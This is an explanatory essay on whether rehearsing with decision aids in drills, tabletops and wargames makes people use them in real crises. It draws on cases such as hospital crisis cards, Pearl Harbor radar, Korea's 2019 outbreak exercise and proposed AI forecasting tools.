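# Rehearsal in exercises and wargames as a condition for using decision aids in real crises

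## Decision aids, exercises and the claim that links them

A decision aid is anything that people prepare in advance to help them judge or choose in a crisis. Examples include a checklist for cardiac arrest, a plan for sharing out casualties among hospitals, a forecasting model and an AI assistant. Hospitals, airlines, armed forces and governments produce such aids and also hold exercises, which are simulated emergencies in which staff practise their response. The claim that links the two is that people under pressure turn to an aid only, or mainly, if they have rehearsed with it. Rehearsal here means practising with the aid itself in a simulated situation, so hearing a lecture about it or having a copy of it does not count.

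The claim matters because people often leave good aids unused. A task force in the anaesthesia department of the University of Chicago wrote a set of crisis cards for events such as cardiac arrest, severe allergic reaction and massive haemorrhage. The department put laminated copies in a labelled top drawer of every anaesthesia machine and introduced them over seven months with lectures and enlarged copies in a common area. Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, asked the clinicians about critical events they had recently handled. The clinicians said they had used any kind of aid in 12 of 180 events before the cards arrived and in 15 of 155 afterwards, which the paper gives as 6% and 9%.

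Those percentages somewhat overstate the neglect. The claim depends on the use rate, the share of real emergencies suited to an aid in which people consulted or followed it, but the Chicago count includes many episodes of low blood pressure and low oxygen for which the department had written no card. The answers also depend on memory. Still, there were cards for massive haemorrhage and cardiac arrest, and after the rollout clinicians gave 19 reasons for not using an aid in a haemorrhage and 12 for not using one in an arrest.

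Poor content is unlikely to explain non-use on this scale, at least for checklists in general. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the protocol for a study in emergency departments, cites an experiment with simulated surgical crises in which teams missed 23% of lifesaving steps without checklists and 6% with them. In another experiment, on a simulated surgical ward, omissions of critical steps fell from 33% to 10% with checklists. Experiments like these measure how much an aid can help when people use it.

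### Aids that run on AI

An epistemic AI tool helps people find out what is true or likely. *Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, describes three such tools in some detail.

One decision aid gives forecasts on request. The user types a question in everyday language, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions with checkable answers, and may ask the user which of them fit. For each, it looks up reference classes (sets of comparable past cases), searches for other information and produces a probability. It then explains the result, including how the precise question may differ from what the user had in mind. AI can already do the forecasting part. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*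 (July 2026), AI models now probably do about as well on that benchmark as superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction.

Another tool automates scenario planning. The user describes a situation and a possible action, and a language model plays the people and organisations involved, step by step, while a "game master" component decides the results of their moves. The system runs the scenario hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome came up and where a small change would have tipped the result. Squishy Computer's *Deep Future* presents an early agent of this general type, which its developer says finishes a multi-day strategic analysis in 15 minutes. Checking the output is harder than producing it, since nobody can test a scenario about 2030 until 2030. A reader with experience in strategic foresight also commented on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*,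 a short version of the sketches, that much of the value of scenario planning comes from putting the relevant people in a room to think about the future for a while. If that is right, a tool that replaces the exercise also removes some of the preparation those people would have gained.

The remaining sketch describes automated analysis of open sources, meaning information anyone can obtain. A user selects a statement or action in a news story and gets a short report on the likely incentives behind it and what it reveals about facts that are not public. The system draws on a database of facts and earlier inferences about the people and organisations concerned. Forethought concedes that plausible theories are easy to generate and that public information alone may not show which is correct.

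Building such tools early could matter even though companies will presumably build them eventually. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months can separate one level of capability from the next. A modest speed-up could therefore mean that a protective capability arrives before the dangerous one it counters.

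This argument depends on people using the tools soon after they become available. Forethought acknowledges this, and recommends improving interfaces, building trusted brands and preparing key institutions to adopt the tools quickly. It also advises people to start using AI applications somewhat before they seem useful, to learn how to use them. Exercises are an obvious place to do that, particularly for the governments, companies and other organisations that Forethought expects to be the main users.

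### What each kind of exercise makes people do

Exercises differ in how much the participants actually do, and so in whether anyone handles the aid.

A drill is practice of one specific operation, usually within one organisation. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the exercise doctrine of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), lists training on new equipment among the purposes of a drill. A drill requires clear procedures beforehand and gives immediate feedback, and evaluators measure the result against a set standard. An anaesthesia team that drills with crisis cards has to open the drawer, find the right card and work from it.

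In a tabletop exercise, participants sit with a facilitator and say what they would do in a scenario. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* distinguishes a basic version, where the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems, from an advanced one, where new messages keep changing the situation and players refer to their existing plans. The format suits a written plan fairly well, since commanders in a real emergency would also read the plan and argue about it. Unless the organisers bring a working copy, it is a poor way to rehearse with a forecasting system, because participants can only say that they would ask for a forecast and don't practise getting or using one.

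Operation-based exercises require staff to carry out their functions, usually in real time and with real equipment. The drill is the smallest type. In a functional or command-post exercise, managers in a coordination centre respond to scripted events, while the movement of people and vehicles is usually imaginary. In a full-scale exercise, people and vehicles actually move. If the response plan calls for a decision aid, staff are expected to use it, and observers can see if they don't.

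A wargame is a simulated conflict or contest in which players' decisions change what happens next. FEMA calls this a game and classes it as a discussion-based exercise because players commit no actual resources, though it may include models and simulations. Players learn what it is like to make decisions while others react. They can also learn to use a particular decision aid, such as a forecasting tool, if the designer includes it. Designers of takeoff exercises, which are tabletops and wargames about very rapid progress in AI, must also choose whether to include one.

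Hospitals in Manchester tried one aid in two of these formats within a week. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes how 108 healthcare responders, most of them commanders, worked through a new plan for distributing mass casualties in a tabletop called Exercise Elsa on 22 March 2017. Seven days later, in Exercise Socrates, ambulance services used the plan in real time to send 187 simulated casualties to hospitals, where staff practised triage using the incoming patient information. On 22 May a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena, and the health service used the plan in its response. In a later survey of responders, 24 of the 28 who had attended Socrates said that the exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond. Of the 13 who had attended Elsa, 5 said the same, and 3 of those 5 had also attended Socrates. The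 numbers are small and the exercises drew different people, but the results fit the idea that operating an aid prepares people better than discussing it.

### Having an aid, knowing of it, using it, using it well

Organisations often assume that success at one of these steps means success at the next. The Chicago department stocked its drawers with cards, and its lectures then did much to make clinicians aware of them. Clinicians gave "not available", a category that covers forgotten aids as well as missing ones, as their reason for non-use 50 times before the rollout and 17 times after. Yet use hardly changed. The most common reason in both surveys was that the clinician already knew what to do or thought an aid would not help, and lectures about where to find the cards would not change that.

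Using an aid well is harder than simply using it, because it requires warranted reliance, which means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A doctor who follows the wrong card and a minister who acts on a confident but mistaken forecast have both used an aid, but they would have done better without it. Forethought lists excessive trust among the dangers of its own tools.

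Kirkpatrick's model, a standard scheme for judging training that Skryabina and colleagues apply to exercises, has four levels. *Reactions* are how satisfied participants were, *learning* is the knowledge or skill they gained, *behaviour* is what they did differently afterwards, and *results* are the effects on what the whole system achieves. The claim about rehearsal is about behaviour, specifically whether people consult or follow the aid in a real emergency. Applause at the end of an exercise is instead evidence about reactions, and a good score on a quiz about the plan is evidence about learning.

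Results can differ between levels. In the survey after the 2017 attacks, which drew nearly all its responses from Manchester, staff who had taken part in the exercises rated their own training as significantly better preparation than other staff rated theirs. Yet 79% of each group reported following their organisation's major incident plan. The comparison is partly between two rehearsed groups, because 46% of the staff who had missed these exercises had practised their plan at some other time in the previous three years. The equal rates therefore do not show that the exercises had no effect on use of the plan. The survey also cannot measure effects on the organisation as a whole, but one interviewee said that the decision to follow the new casualty plan on the night depended on the confidence that Exercise Socrates had given them.

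A good outcome also does not prove that anyone used the aid. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, examined 13 cases of unreliable airspeed readings on Airbus A330 and A340 aircraft for their inquiry into the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. They found no sign that any of the crews had applied the written procedure for that failure, or the steps pilots are supposed to know by heart. Only four crews had failed to identify the problem. All 13 aircraft nevertheless stayed within their safe flight limits.

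### A weak form and a strong form

The claim that decision aids need rehearsal can mean two things. In an invented example, 200 teams each face an emergency suited to a certain aid, and half of them have rehearsed with it. If the weak form of the claim is true, the rehearsed teams use the aid at a higher rate than the others. If the strong form is true, rehearsal is a condition for use, so almost none of the 100 unrehearsed teams use the aid.

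| | Used the aid | Did not use it | Use rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed teams | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Unrehearsed teams | 30 | 70 | 30% |

Teams that had rehearsed with the aid used it at twice the rate of teams that had not, so the weak form of the claim holds. The strong form fails because 30 teams used the aid without having practised with it, and they account for a third of all use. For the strong form to hold, the use rate among unrehearsed teams would have to fall to about 2 in 100.

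Suppose that only 2 in 100 of the rehearsed teams also used the aid. The strong form would still be true, since hardly anyone uses the aid without rehearsal, but rehearsal would make no difference. The Chicago survey therefore cannot settle much by itself, because it has no group that rehearsed with the cards. Its 9% use rate after lectures is low enough to fit the strong form, but a group that rehearsed might have used the cards just as rarely. Comparisons that include both groups can also mislead. If keen people sign up for exercises, they may use aids more often whether or not the exercise taught them anything.

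If the strong form of the claim is true, an agency that buys a forecasting system and never exercises with it has largely wasted its money. If only the weak form is true, exercises are one way to get the system used more, and the agency should compare their cost with that of the alternatives.

There are roughly three views on how much rehearsal affects whether people use decision aids in a crisis. Advocates of rehearsal think it is decisive, because people in a crisis fall back on what they have practised. Others put more weight on everyday use and good design, and expect people to turn to tools they have used recently, provided they are easy to use. Sceptics think exercises mostly reassure the organisations that hold them.

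## The case that people under pressure use what they have practised

Advocates of rehearsal start from how people respond to threat. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed earlier research and argued that individuals, groups and organisations react to threat in much the same way. They take in less information, because they attend to fewer things and use fewer channels. Control also tightens, with fewer and more senior people making decisions. Both changes push them towards the responses they have learned best.

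If this is right, people in a crisis are less likely to use a decision aid they don't know well. An anaesthetist who has treated many haemorrhages from memory has a well-learned response that doesn't include taking a card out of a drawer, and the emergency makes the anaesthetist less likely to try something new. On this view, lectures and good design can do little because they don't change the habit, and only practice can make reaching for the aid part of it. This extends the theory, however, since Staw and colleagues collected no new data and wrote about responses to threat in general.

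Research on experts supports a similar conclusion. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed fire commanders about difficult, non-routine incidents they had handled, and examined 156 of their decisions. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side in fewer than 12% of these decisions. In over 80%, the commander had recognised the situation as a familiar type, and a typical action had come to mind along with it. The researchers called this recognition-primed decision making.

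To use an aid that sets out several options with a probability for each, commanders therefore have to do something they rarely do in a fire. If they have practised with it, consulting it might become one of the actions that come to mind. The fire study didn't test this, since it dealt with experience from real fires and relied on what commanders remembered. The finding can also count against using aids at all. People who recognise a situation at once may see no reason to look anything up, as the Chicago clinicians often didn't. Advocates would reply that experts might change their minds after missing a step in a drill.

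### From the alarm to the aid

Before acting on a decision aid, a person has to recognise that the situation calls for it, remember that it exists, find it, understand its output and trust it. They also need the authority to act, and usually a colleague's agreement.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are six such steps and each succeeds 80% of the time when the previous ones have succeeded. The team uses the aid in only 26% of emergencies (0.8⁶). Making one step perfect raises that to just 33%, while raising all six to 95% brings it to 74%. This may be why an organisation can put an aid within everyone's reach and see almost no change in use. The best argument for rehearsal is that it works on every step at once, whereas keeping the aid in a labelled drawer works on one or two.

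The strength of the evidence varies a lot from step to step. It is fairly good for recognition, since experienced people in the fire study relied heavily on recognising situations. Practice can add to the situations a person recognises, and can include the aid in each. But recognising the problem is not enough, since most of the Airbus crews with unreliable airspeed readings identified the fault but apparently did not apply the procedure for it.

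The claim that practice helps people remember the aid is an inference from the general account of threat. If people under stress keep fewer things in mind, an aid they have only heard about is likely to be among the first things they forget. Practice should help them associate the aid with the event in which they need it. Lectures can also help, and did much to make the Chicago clinicians aware of their cards.

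People who have practised finding the aid will find it more quickly in a crisis. During a cardiac arrest, even a one-minute search may be too long. An exercise can also reveal that the aid is in a locked drawer or that its password has expired. The organisation can then fix the problem for everyone, including staff who missed the exercise.

Reading an aid's output can take considerable skill. On 15 August 1940 German bombers attacked the north of England, where radar operators had much less experience than those in the south. *Radar Contact!* (DeGering, 2018) recounts that the northern operators estimated the force at about 30 aircraft, but the fighter pilots sent to meet it found well over 100. The southern operators had gained their extra experience partly from real raids, so the episode shows the value of familiarity rather than of exercises in particular.

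The effect of practice on trust is harder to establish. The theory predicts that frightened people will prefer their own habitual judgement to an unfamiliar source, and practice gives them a chance to see the source perform. The evidence for this is only testimony, such as that of the Manchester responder who said an exercise had given them the confidence to follow the casualty plan. Practice may also lead people to trust an aid more than they should.

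The last step, authority, follows most directly from the work of Staw and colleagues. If control moves upwards under threat, an analyst who has practised with a forecasting tool may find that the decision now belongs to a minister who has never seen it, and the analyst's practice then achieves little. An exercise would have to include the principal, who would make the decision in a real crisis, and give juniors practice in pressing a point with that person. Plotnick and Turoff (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, argue that crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question each other, can make responses under threat less rigid. They base this on a synthesis of theory and earlier findings, and do not apply it to decision aids.

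The same theory also suggests a risk in rehearsal. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later review written for emergency managers, accepts that learned responses sometimes work but concludes that they often do harm when the threat is large and new. Practice strengthens whatever response people rehearse, so those who practised following a flood plan may follow it in an emergency that only looks like a flood.

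### Radar in Britain and Hawaii

The development of early radar illustrates these steps. A radar station can detect aircraft, but people have to work out whether the aircraft are hostile and direct fighters to them. In August 1936, when Britain's first operational station was still under construction, the scientist Henry Tizard asked three Royal Air Force officers and an engineer at Biggin Hill, an airfield south-east of London, to develop a way of doing this.

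In DeGering's account, they started with a geometrical method. A controller on the ground drew a line on the map from the fighters to the bombers and measured the angle between that line and the bombers' course. The fighters then set off at the same angle from their end of the line. The two courses and the line made a triangle with two equal sides, so if both groups flew at the same speed, they met at its tip.

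This worked until the bombers in the trials began to change course and the calculation took too long. During one trial the station commander noticed an error in the controller's working, judged a new heading by eye and called it out, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that an experienced controller could do much of the job by instinct, and widened the trials to include more aircraft and controllers. Over the next year his team learned that the best controllers could manage up to four interceptions at once. With practice, controllers had replaced calculation with something much like the recognition that Klein and colleagues later found among fire commanders.

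The first air exercise with the new radar station, in September 1936, was a disaster. By April 1937 the station was routinely plotting aircraft out to 80 miles in exercises. Several stations could report the same aircraft, so for an exercise in August 1937 the researchers set up an experimental "filter room", where staff sorted out the duplicates before passing the plots on. Fighter Command later installed one at its headquarters. The chain of stations began a constant watch in April 1939. When the Battle of Britain began in July 1940, the RAF had been practising ground-directed interception for almost four years. Sir Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, later judged that the system had worked effectively and that nothing else could have given the same warnings, according to WW2Today's *'Enemy Sighted'*. He was assessing his own system, but he had used it in battle.

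The US Army had radar in Hawaii too. On 7 December 1941, two privates at the Opana station, on the north coast of Oahu, detected a large group of aircraft at 7:02 am and tracked it until about 7:40, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. They telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, where staff were supposed to identify aircraft and direct fighters. The soldiers who marked aircraft on the map had left at seven, and the only officer present was Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot.

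Tyler told the Roberts Commission, an official inquiry, that he had seen the plotting board in operation only once before, and said "I did not know what my duties were" (*Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*). At about 7:20 the Opana operator reported a large number of aircraft. Tyler had heard a radio station on his way to work, which made him suspect that American bombers were flying in from the mainland. He told the operator not to worry about it. About half an hour later he heard the attack on Pearl Harbor and took it for Navy bombing practice.

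The equipment had worked, and so had its operators. Colonel Kenneth Bergquist, who did much to set up the centre, later said in the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of Colonel Kenneth P. Bergquist* that the radar operators and plotters were fairly well trained. But he considered only three officers, himself included, sufficiently trained to act as controllers. He also said that the Navy, the bomber command and the Army's headquarters in Hawaii had not supplied the liaison officers who would have known where their own aircraft were. One general usually answered requests for them by saying they "couldn't be spared". Bergquist had expected the officers on duty to call him if anything came up, but he could not recall telling them to.

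So the warning failed at the steps of interpretation and authority, where the people responsible had the least practice. This is one of the best historical illustrations of the view that people use what they have practised.

The comparison is not proof, because Britain and Hawaii differed in many other ways. Britain had been at war for ten months when the Battle of Britain began and expected to be bombed, whereas Tyler believed he was attending a drill. The British stations kept constant watch, while the Hawaiian ones were under orders to operate from four to seven in the morning, and only Opana was still running when the attackers came within range. *The Women's Air Raid Defense Organisation*, a history of the women who later staffed the Hawaiian centre, adds that the plotters could tell friend from foe only by checking flight plans, and that the day of the attack was their first day off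 in a month. Money and institutional support were also unequal. Alexander, in *'Despised and Neglected'?*, argues that Britain developed its air defences continuously from 1922 to 1940, with politicians, strategists and the air force working towards the same goal. In Hawaii the Signal Corps and the Air Corps disagreed about who should set up the radar, which Bergquist thought had delayed the work by about a month.

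At the inquiry, General Russell suggested to Bergquist that even a fully trained staff would have been no help if they had gone off duty at seven. Bergquist agreed, but said that with a full, trained staff the centre would have been operating around the clock. Russell treated practice and staffing as separate causes, while Bergquist thought both depended on whether senior officers took air defence seriously. After the attack, Bergquist said, he only had to snap his fingers to get what he wanted. He had the missing people within a day or two, and had trained them and got the centre working in about a week.

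That week weakens the claim that British success came mainly from years of rehearsal. The Hawaiian centre did not face a second attack of the same kind, so nobody knows how well it would have performed, and it already had a core of trained operators to build on. Even so, much of the gap seems to have been due to low priority, and it closed almost overnight after the bombing.

Some people in Hawaii had practised. Bergquist conducted the first trial runs with two radar sets that summer, opened an air defence school in October and held exercises with several sets in November. He was also rotating fighter pilots through the centre to learn the system, which is why Tyler was there that Sunday. The training may have done harm in one respect. Tyler had last seen the board during practice, and the plots looked to him like "the usual thing", so he had a harmless explanation ready for them.

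### South Korea's exercise of December 2019

The Korean case is closer to modern crisis planning. After an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, in 2015, the public criticised the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for its response. In 2018 the agency formed a task force to prepare for outbreaks of unknown cause. The group sorted diseases into five types by their symptoms and wrote a diagnostic algorithm for each. The algorithm for respiratory disease listed the samples laboratory staff should take and the known pathogens they should rule out.

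On 17 December 2019, 22 people worked through a tabletop exercise based on these preparations, described in *2019 Tabletop Exercise for Laboratory Diagnosis and Analyses of Unknown Disease Outbreaks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2020). In the scenario, a Korean family returns from a tour of China with severe pneumonia. The father and grandfather die, a nurse falls ill, and tests for known diseases come back negative. Participants, who included the head of the laboratory centre, had cards listing their individual tasks. They discussed how to send out investigators, trace contacts through card payments and location data, exclude known pathogens, grow the virus and sequence its genes. In the scenario they identified a new coronavirus as the cause, and the exercise ended with the case closed after four imaginary weeks without a new patient. During the discussion, participants saw that a test for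 any coronavirus, including ones from animals, would be useful.

Two weeks later the city of Wuhan announced an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia. Kim, Kang and colleagues describe what followed in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*. On 3 January the task force decided to test suspected cases with its respiratory algorithm, and added a general coronavirus test. The first suspected patient, on 7 January, tested negative for everything. As more became known about the disease, the team cut the number of pathogens it tested for from 34 to 13 and then to nine. On 19 January it tested a traveller from Wuhan who had fallen ill at Incheon airport. The traveller tested positive for a coronavirus and negative for the other eight viruses, and sequencing matched the new virus exactly, which made this South Korea's first confirmed case. By 9 March, 118 institutions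 could together carry out about 20,000 tests a day.

This example shows two benefits of exercises. The staff used an algorithm that they had practised applying, as advocates of rehearsal would predict. The agency also learned from the exercise that it needed a general coronavirus test. Exercises can improve an aid in this way, as Tizard's trials did for British radar. But a better aid can help people who never attended the exercise, so its use is not evidence that practice makes people more likely to use an aid. The laboratory staff also had an advantage over an anaesthetist with a new card, because genetic testing was already part of their job.

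Almost all the evidence for the exercise's importance comes from people who ran it. The agency's staff wrote both papers, which share several authors, after they knew the outcome. The claim reached the public through a Reuters report published by RNZ, *South Korean emergency exercise led to faster Covid-19 response* (2020), which drew on an undisclosed government document and an interview with Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the drill. Lee said the drill had saved much time in developing tests and identifying cases. He also called the choice of scenario "blind luck". Hwang (2020), an outside academic, listed the exercise first in *Ten decisive scenes in the COVID-19 epidemic of South Korea*, but he did so four days after the Reuters report and may have relied on it.

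The accounts also disagree about when the experts developed the algorithm, which affects how much credit the exercise deserves. According to Reuters, they developed it in response to the December scenario. The agency's papers date the work to 2018, and they are the better source because the task force wrote them. If they are right, the most important aid existed before the exercise, and the agency might well have used it in January anyway.

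Korea had other advantages. KCDC's *The current COVID 19 situation and response measures in Republic of Korea* (2020) lists the agency's additional isolation rooms, a manual for new infectious diseases and a recently completed emergency operations centre. China released the virus's genome on 12 January, and the next day the World Health Organization shared a specific test, which the Koreans adapted. Emergency rules let companies sell test kits without the usual clinical validation, a step that *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* connects with the country's very high number of tests. The exercise may have saved days or weeks at the start, but it can explain only part of the 20,000 tests a day in March.

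### Cases chosen after the event

People know about these cases because of how they ended. Someone who wants to show that rehearsal matters can start with a famous success and look for an earlier exercise, or start with a famous failure and look for gaps in training. Large organisations hold many exercises and always have gaps, so the search will usually succeed. If American fighters had met the Japanese aircraft north of Oahu, people would now cite Bergquist's October school and November exercises as evidence of the value of practice. If the new disease of 2020 had been a haemorrhagic fever, few people outside the Korean agency would have heard of its coronavirus exercise. A fairer test would start with a list of exercises drawn up before anyone knew which emergencies would follow, and would count the rehearsed aids that nobody used.

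Organisations that rehearse also tend to differ from those that don't. Britain remembered the German air raids of the First World War, and Korea had recently had an embarrassing epidemic. Fear of a repeat gave both countries reason to hold exercises, but also to spend money, hire specialists and give them authority. Rehearsal may therefore be partly a sign that an organisation takes a danger seriously. If so, ordering an indifferent organisation to hold an exercise would achieve much less than one would expect from these cases. To separate the effect of practice from that of commitment, researchers would need to compare similar teams that have the same aid and the same backing, where only some have practised with the aid.

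## The case that everyday use and good design matter more

Some designers of emergency information systems doubt that drills can make a tool useful in a crisis if staff never use it otherwise. They would rather have staff handle a crisis with the tools they use on an ordinary working day. Turoff, Chumer and colleagues (2004) write in *The Design of a Dynamic Emergency Response Management Information System (DERMIS)* that a system "not used on a regular basis before an emergency will never be of use ...".

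Taken literally, the premise that people will use an aid in a crisis only if they use it every day is too strong for decision aids in general. The Manchester casualty plan had no role in daily work, yet the health service used it after just two exercises. The premise may hold better for software, since a plan is not an information system. It is more useful to ask whether everyday use does more than rehearsal to get an aid used in a crisis.

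### Where the premise came from

The premise grew out of work at the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, an agency in the president's office that could take command of federal resources, including the military, in a declared emergency. Murray Turoff, who worked there, states it in almost the same words in his 2002 column *Past and Future Emergency Response Information Systems*. He presents it as part of the agency's philosophy, which drew on the lore of senior civil servants and consultants, some of whom had served in the Second World War. The premise therefore comes from practitioners' experience rather than from a study.

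Supporters of everyday use have at least one good example, though it supports drills just as much. After the first great blackout in the north-eastern United States, power companies set up an emergency telephone system so that their control centres could stop a failure from spreading. When the next great failure began about a decade later, nobody used the system for 11 hours, by which time the grid had collapsed. Staff had forgotten that the system existed. They would hardly have forgotten a telephone they used every morning, but they would probably also have remembered one they tested every few months.

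The agency's own system fits the premise less well. In 1971 the agency had to monitor a national freeze on wages and prices. Within a week, its staff turned software they had developed for consulting panels of experts remotely into EMISARI, a system for sharing data and messages. *Emisari* (Renner, Bechtold and colleagues, 1973) describes how users at a terminal chose from successive numbered lists, usually reaching the right function within three choices. They could attach messages to figures, so anyone who looked up an odd number saw that it had a comment. A human "monitor" could change what data the system collected, and over the three months of the freeze staff repeatedly redefined nearly everything except the list of users. The builders reported that people needed only basic instruction to get started and then taught themselves.

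In EMISARI's first emergency, people relied on a system that none of them had used before. Good design seems to have made up for much of their lack of practice. Senior managers also used the system themselves, and every office that had to supply data got something useful back. The freeze lasted three months, so users had time to learn on the job, which they would not have during a cardiac arrest. Over the next decade, 200 to 300 people around the country used EMISARI in strikes, fuel shortages and natural disasters, and by then many of them presumably knew it well.

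### Making the crisis tool an ordinary tool

The obvious way to satisfy the premise is to make the emergency system useful every day. *IS Capability for Incident Management and the DERMIS Design Premises* (Van Den Eede, Muhren and colleagues, 2006) reports the 2004 paper's view that everyday use is much more effective than isolated training sessions, and adds that it partly removes the need for training and simulation. The two papers share an author. Turoff suggested that organisations use their emergency systems to deal with their frequent minor crises, such as delays and cost overruns. Outside experts would use the same system between emergencies to exchange professional information.

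Turoff and colleagues set out nine premises in all and derive eight general design principles from them and from earlier research. Several of the premises have direct consequences for the software:

- Nobody can predict who will do which job, so the system should describe each role and what it requires. An exhausted person can then hand the job over.
- Almost everything in a crisis departs from the plan, so users must be able to rearrange the system while it is running.
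- People need protection from a flood of information, but they must still be able to reach whatever the system has filtered out.

The everyday-tool principle suits general-purpose aids, such as communication systems, forecasting tools and AI assistants. EMISARI, for example, could also serve in a coal strike because its design was not specific to wages or prices. The principle offers little to people who write aids for one rare event, such as a card for cardiac arrest, because nobody has an everyday use for such an aid.

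The strongest reason to prefer everyday use to exercises is that exercises leave most people out. Turoff, White and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Emergency Response Management for Large Scale Decision Making in Extreme Events*, argue that the people who must work together in an extreme event are very unlikely all to have trained together. They mention an October snowstorm that cut power to more than a million people in upstate New York, some for as long as ten days. The response involved local governments, a power company, the National Guard, the Coast Guard, the Red Cross and many others. No exercise could have included everyone. If all the responders had used one system in their normal work, they would at least have known how to operate it, and might have learned whom to trust. But getting dozens of organisations to adopt the same daily system could be as hard as getting them into the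 same exercise.

Both sides agree that people need experience with a tool before a crisis, but they disagree about whether people gain it better from real work or from simulation. Turoff and colleagues titled their premise "System Training and Simulation", and an organisation could arguably meet it with frequent drills. Meesters, Nespeca and Comes (2019), in *Designing Disaster Information Management Systems 2.0*, note that professional responders can train and exercise with specialised systems, whereas the public mostly cannot. They therefore rewrite the premise for communities to say that crisis systems should build on the systems people use in normal life.

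Meesters and colleagues point to WhatsApp, which responders and residents used extensively after the 2015 earthquake in Nepal and the earthquake and tsunami in Sulawesi, Indonesia. They also cite research showing that people frustrated by complicated interfaces or poor coverage go back to the simplest means of communication, particularly in the immediate response. Gallaudet University, which mainly serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students, argued similarly in a 2005 presentation that people should be able to call the emergency services from their everyday phones, because people who panic rely on reflexes and are in no position to learn a special procedure.

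WhatsApp's popularity in disasters is good evidence that people will use an everyday tool in an emergency without drilling for it. It doesn't show whether they would have ignored a better tool that they had practised with. An everyday tool may also be a poor fit for the job. In these disasters people created many separate WhatsApp groups, which probably made it hard to see the whole situation.

### When skipping the aid is reasonable

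A related argument is that people skip aids because the aids are clumsy or tell them what they already know, as many of the Chicago clinicians said of their cards. If so, more practice would not fix the problem.

Consulting an aid takes time and attention, so the user has to judge whether it is worthwhile. In an invented example, an ambulance coordinator thinks a forecasting tool would change one decision in 20 and save ten minutes each time. The average gain is 30 seconds per consultation (10 minutes ÷ 20). If a forecast takes two minutes to get, the coordinator is right not to bother. Practice might cut that to one minute, which is still too long. A designer could put the forecast on a screen the coordinator already watches, where it takes five seconds to read. The tool could also raise an alert only when its forecast conflicts with the coordinator's plan, so that a larger share of consultations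 would change a decision.

All this depends on the coordinator's estimate of one in 20, which may be wrong. The surgical teams that missed lifesaving steps in simulated crises probably didn't know it at the time. People who underrate an aid need to find out what they miss without it, and they can do that safely in a drill. The design argument is strongest where users are right that the aid adds little or takes too long.

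In a 2007 article, Carver and Turoff say that designers of emergency systems should aim to demand as little effort as possible from users, let them concentrate without interruption, support improvisation and help people trust one another. These aims can conflict. For example, an alert that appears only when the user has missed something saves effort but also interrupts.

*Architecture for an Emergency Lane on the NII*, a 1990s paper on information technology for emergency managers, reports that after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, observers often remarked that they had never seen "so many computers lining the walls with no one using the information". Both views can explain this. The paper partly blames design, because managers who receive too much information decide from experience, just as they do when they receive too little. It therefore recommends showing them an interactive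 picture of the emergency instead of large amounts of data. It also blames a lack of trust in the new technology, and recommends simulation exercises to address that.

### AI on an ordinary day

An agency that accepted the everyday-tool principle would use an AI forecasting system routinely, not only in crises. Its staff might ask the system every week about delivery delays, staff shortages or votes in the legislature. The outcomes would soon be known, so after a few months staff could compare them with the forecasts and learn where the system tends to go wrong. Exercises can't easily provide this because their designers usually decide what happens, so a forecast that comes true may only have matched the script. But regular use can also make people trust a tool too much, especially if they don't track its accuracy.

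Operating the tool should be less of an obstacle than it was in 1971, because people can ask an AI assistant questions in everyday language. They still have to learn what to ask, how far to trust the answer and whether the rules let them act on it.

AI is probably not yet an everyday tool in much of the US government. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025. That was 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, although clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the growth. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total, while 11 small ones reported 60 uses combined. Of the projects whose stage was reported, nearly 60% were pilots or not yet deployed. These are counts of projects, so they don't show how many officials use AI daily, or whether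 the people who would manage a crisis are among them.

Even daily use may be poor preparation for a crisis if it consists of drafting emails, because that teaches people little about questioning a forecast.

Better tools alone may not make AI part of ordinary work. *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that building a technology and waiting for users has failed more often than it has worked. European engineers led the early development of the car, but the United States created the mass market, helped by assembly lines, higher wages and new roads. The article is about companies, and cites census surveys that show low AI adoption among them. Government agencies face further obstacles, including the shortages of technical staff, risk-averse culture and slow procurement listed by Brookings. Agencies also start planning their budgets a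 year and a half before the financial year begins, so a pilot project can be obsolete before it reaches full scale. The speed at which AI changes is also a problem for rehearsal, because staff who practised with a tool last year may have to use a very different one in a crisis.

### Adopting AI after the crisis has started

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* describes two possible outcomes if the US government remains slow to adopt AI. The government might become too weak to handle the dangers of advanced AI. Alternatively, a crisis or sudden change of priorities might push agencies into adopting powerful AI systems in a hurry. An agency that adopts AI gradually has time to train staff, test systems and add safeguards, whereas one in a hurry is likely to skip some of these steps. Forethought warns that hasty adoption could lead to unsafe deployment and let others exploit the systems to subvert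 the government's independence.

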